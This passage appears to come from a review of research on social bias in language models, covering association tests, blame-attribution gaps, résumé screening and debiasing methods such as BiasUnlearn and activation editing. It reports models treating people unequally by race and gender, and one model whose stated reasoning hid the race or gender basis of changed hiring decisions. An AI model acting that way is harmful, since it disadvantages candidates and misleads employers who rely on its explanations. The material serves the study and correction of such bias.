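A score of 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum. When GPT-4 had to match each of 14 school subjects with "boy" or "girl", it matched five of the seven arts subjects with "girl" and five of the seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 0.43. When the choice was "black" or "white", it matched all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", for a score of 1. On average, the models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

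*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same split between direct and indirect questions in seven models, in both English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but when asked indirectly they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for bias in the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning, instead of in its answers. The paper is a preprint of a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in November 2026. Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, which people complete more slowly when the sorting rule goes against a stereotype, and used token count in place of time. For example, they told a model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then asked where "Steve"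 belonged.

They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of each question. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical rule in the tests on race and gender. It often recognised the test, and it refused 21% of the questions, mostly those that asked it to follow a stereotype. In contrast, 85% of o3-mini's refusals were on questions that asked it to go against a stereotype.

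All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones than for the reverse pairings. The extra tokens may therefore reflect how unusual a pairing is in the training text, rather than anything specific to people. They also don't show that a model treats anyone worse, since a model can reason for longer and reach the same answer.

### Do associations predict decisions?

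Bai and colleagues tried to answer this with a second test, in which a model makes a choice about people. In one case, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Across the stereotypes, the odds of a biased decision were 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. If a decision had a 50% chance of going against the disadvantaged group at a score of 0, it would have a 73% chance at a score of 1.

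This evidence is weaker than it looks. To compare the two tests, Bai and colleagues put them in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had its own word pairings in its context when it made the decision and may have continued the pattern. The decisions also closely resemble the word pairings, as the researchers acknowledge. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it was much less biased. In 91% of cases it agreed that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

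Other evidence is mixed on whether measured bias predicts a model's behaviour. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. But most earlier studies of older models found little relation between a pretrained model's bias and its behaviour after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be because those studies used different measures before and after fine-tuning. An association score is therefore a good reason to test a model's decisions, but not a substitute for testing them.

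### Who gets the blame

Recent audits have looked for unequal treatment in the advice models give. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour in which the person responsible asks a chatbot for its opinion. In one, someone who keeps bees with a partner has diverted the money for the bees' winter sugar. Each account has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rated whether each reply put all the blame on the person asking.

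| Model | Relationship conflicts: man / woman | Public conflicts: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% / 67.9% | 78.2% / 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% / 66.6% | 61.4% / 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% / 61.0% | 71.4% / 66.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% / 39.3% | 70.9% / 68.2% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% / 88.2% | 84.3% / 82.5% |

*Rate of full blame for the person asking, for five of the ten models that Si and colleagues tested.*

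Across all ten models, men received full blame more often than women, by about 23 percentage points in relationship conflicts and 6 points in public ones. Women received more sympathy and more explanations of their behaviour. The gap was smaller for more serious misconduct. Gemini's ratings could have been biased, but GPT-5.4's ratings showed the same direction for 97.5% of the gaps, and human readers who did not know the person's gender mostly agreed with Gemini's ratings.

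All the couples in the relationship conflicts are heterosexual, so changing the person asking from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. The gap could therefore come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women, or both.

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault, and rewrote each for all four combinations of genders. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models in the study excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three of them blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

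The other person's gender made the larger difference. Depending on the model, the odds of blame were 9% to 52% lower when the writer was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. These ratios matter mainly in close cases. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blame to 90%, but a 1% chance only to about 8.5%.

Changing one person's gender changed between 5 and 19% of verdicts. Many of these changes were probably random, since GPT-5 mini sometimes gave a different verdict when it read the same text again. Random changes should favour men as often as women, so a better measure of bias is the number of changes that favoured women minus the number that favoured men, which was between 1.7 and 5.2% of all comparisons.

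The size of the effect depends on the test. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a November 2026 study in which men received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and relies on the model ignoring information it still encodes. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed list of fairness principles. The models decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés carried names that signalled race and gender.

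In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gap between Black and White candidates to about two percentage points or less in all four open models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

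The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Phrases in Meta's description about wanting people from all backgrounds might have explained this, but the gaps remained when the researchers deleted those phrases.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This may be partly because a preference changes a decision only when the candidate is near the borderline. If a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, the gap will be close to zero whatever its preferences. A simple test may therefore miss a gap that would appear under stricter selection.

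An employer could not have found the bias by reading the models' stated reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The broader evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced implicit bias only in some cases. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, and Si and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes widened the gaps in blame.

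Sivakumar and colleagues examined whether prompting changes a model's underlying pattern of bias. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, like "The lawyer phoned the secretary because she was late". For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it for a male pronoun than for a female one. They did this first with the model's raw next-token probabilities and then with a multiple-choice question.

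The correlation between the two sets of gaps was 0.94 or more in all four models. Adding examples that went against the stereotypes could reduce the gaps, but the correlation stayed at 0.90 or more. None of the debiasing instructions worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

However, bias can shrink even when the correlation is high. If prompting halved every occupation's gap, the correlation would be 1. Something close to this happened in Llama 3 70B, whose average gap fell from 22% to 10% when it answered a question, but which still associated the same occupations with men and the same ones with women.

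### Training on preferences

Training on people's preferences works well against insults and open stereotypes because a rater can see them in a single reply. Unequal treatment is harder to see, since a rater who reads a stern reply to a man can't tell that the model would have replied more gently to a woman.

This may be why the associations with dialect survived. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback improved models' statements about African Americans but not their associations with the dialect, which widened the gap between the two. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers to their tests, and it missed most of the bias.

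Sivakumar and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, an early part of post-training that uses example responses. Tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but in Mistral and Falcon the gaps before tuning had a correlation above 0.98 with the gaps after it. Post-training can also increase a bias. When Si and colleagues compared versions of a small Qwen model, the instruction-tuned ones were often more punitive towards men than the base model was.

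Developers could instead reward a model for treating matched pairs of people alike. They would first have to decide which pairs should get the same answer, and this is not always obvious, as with the questions about the draft and headwear.

### Unlearning stereotypes

Unlearning means training a finished model to make particular text less probable. In its simplest form, it reverses ordinary training and raises the penalty on that text without limit, which can ruin the model's language. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, describe a more careful method called BiasUnlearn. If r is the probability of a stereotypical text divided by its probability in the original model, the training minimises

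(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. The strength of the push on the text's log-probability is then 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, it starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before, and keeps shrinking. Simple unlearning would keep pushing at full strength.

The method also trains the model on anti-stereotypical versions of the same texts, and penalises changes to its predictions on unrelated texts. If the model starts to prefer anti-stereotypes, the method swaps the roles of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical texts.

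Liu and colleagues trained and tested the method on separate parts of StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and professions. For the context "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation says he doesn't speak English, another says he went to college and is a teacher, and an irrelevant one is about dogs. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotype to the second kind of continuation, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a sensible continuation to the irrelevant one.

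| Method | Stereotype score | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7 | – |
| Training on anti-stereotypical text only | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias (uses the prompt to detect and suppress biased words) | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| BiasEdit (changes selected parameters) | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 |

*Results for Llama 3 8B, from Liu and colleagues.*

BiasUnlearn also brought the scores of Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-2 close to 50, with little loss of language ability. Scores also improved on CrowS-Pairs, a test with different sentences, where Llama 3's score for religion fell from 74 to 52. The parameter changes still reduced bias when the researchers transferred them from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version. This supports their view that the bias comes from pretraining and persists through later training.

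The success is real, but the score measures which sentences a model assigns higher probability to. Because a score of 50 is an average, a model could reach it by strongly favoring stereotypes about half the groups and anti-stereotypes about the other half. The score also doesn't show how the model would choose between job applicants when the prompt includes a company's careers page.

### Editing the model's activations

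Karvonen and Marks did test their own remedy under those conditions. The researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce, for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gave the direction for race. They did the same for gender. They then changed every activation v to

v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is again the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages of v · u. If v · u averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2, and the edit sets v · u to 2 for everyone. Bolukbasi's method would set it to 0, a value the model might rarely produce. In preliminary tests, deleting the directions that way left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

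The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés with realistic company details. It also reduced the preference for graduates of Black colleges, although the researchers had built it from other signals of race. Karvonen and Marks review an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly between prompts.

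Most models lost little general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, but by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Of the remedies here, this one has the best evidence for a practical decision, but it has clear limits. An employer can't edit a commercial model's activations, though the model's developer could. The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, used résumés from information technology, and mostly left out job descriptions. Gonen and Goldberg's result also suggests that other traces of race and gender may remain in the activations and could affect the model's output on a different task.

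### Side effects on other biases

Removing one bias can make another worse. Chand and colleagues tested this on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They targeted one of StereoSet's four categories at a time and measured all four. They tried removing a direction from the activations in one layer, removing a direction from the activations in the last five layers, using BiasEdit, and adding an instruction to the prompt.

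The methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but often increased other biases or made the models less coherent. Chand and colleagues attribute this to overlap in how models represent concepts. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the directions for gender and religion is 0.3, and a text's activation has a value of 2 along the gender direction and 0 along the religion direction. Removing the gender component changes the religion value from 0 to −2 × 0.3, or −0.6, so the model no longer represents the text as neutral about religion.

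The religion category has only 78 test items, so four changed answers would move its score by five points, and small side effects there could be due to chance. The models were also small. But the finding is a good reason to doubt any method whose developers measured only the bias they set out to remove.

BiasUnlearn seems to avoid the problem, perhaps because it trains on all four categories together. On CrowS-Pairs, though, Liu and colleagues reported results only for gender, race and religion, three of the test's nine categories, and the training had covered all three. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks did not check whether their edit changed how models treated older or disabled candidates.

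### What an audit can establish

A developer or employer can realistically aim for a small gap between particular groups, on a particular task and measure. To show that the gap is small, they need enough test cases. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision on n matched pairs of résumés, and the decision differs within a share d of the pairs. If the gap is small, its 95% margin of error is about

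1.96 × √(d/n)

If 5% of the decisions differ, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 500 pairs, about 1 point with 2,000 and about 0.4 with 10,000. With 100 pairs it is more than 4 points, so an audit of that size could easily miss the kind of gap that remained after activation editing.

The test should use the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and company details, since adding such details brought back an 11-point gap. It should also include proxies such as colleges, and groups the developer wasn't trying to help. Because a new model version or a reworded prompt can change the result, the employer would have to repeat the test after each change. A program can do this once the résumés exist, but someone still has to check how the model describes the candidates.
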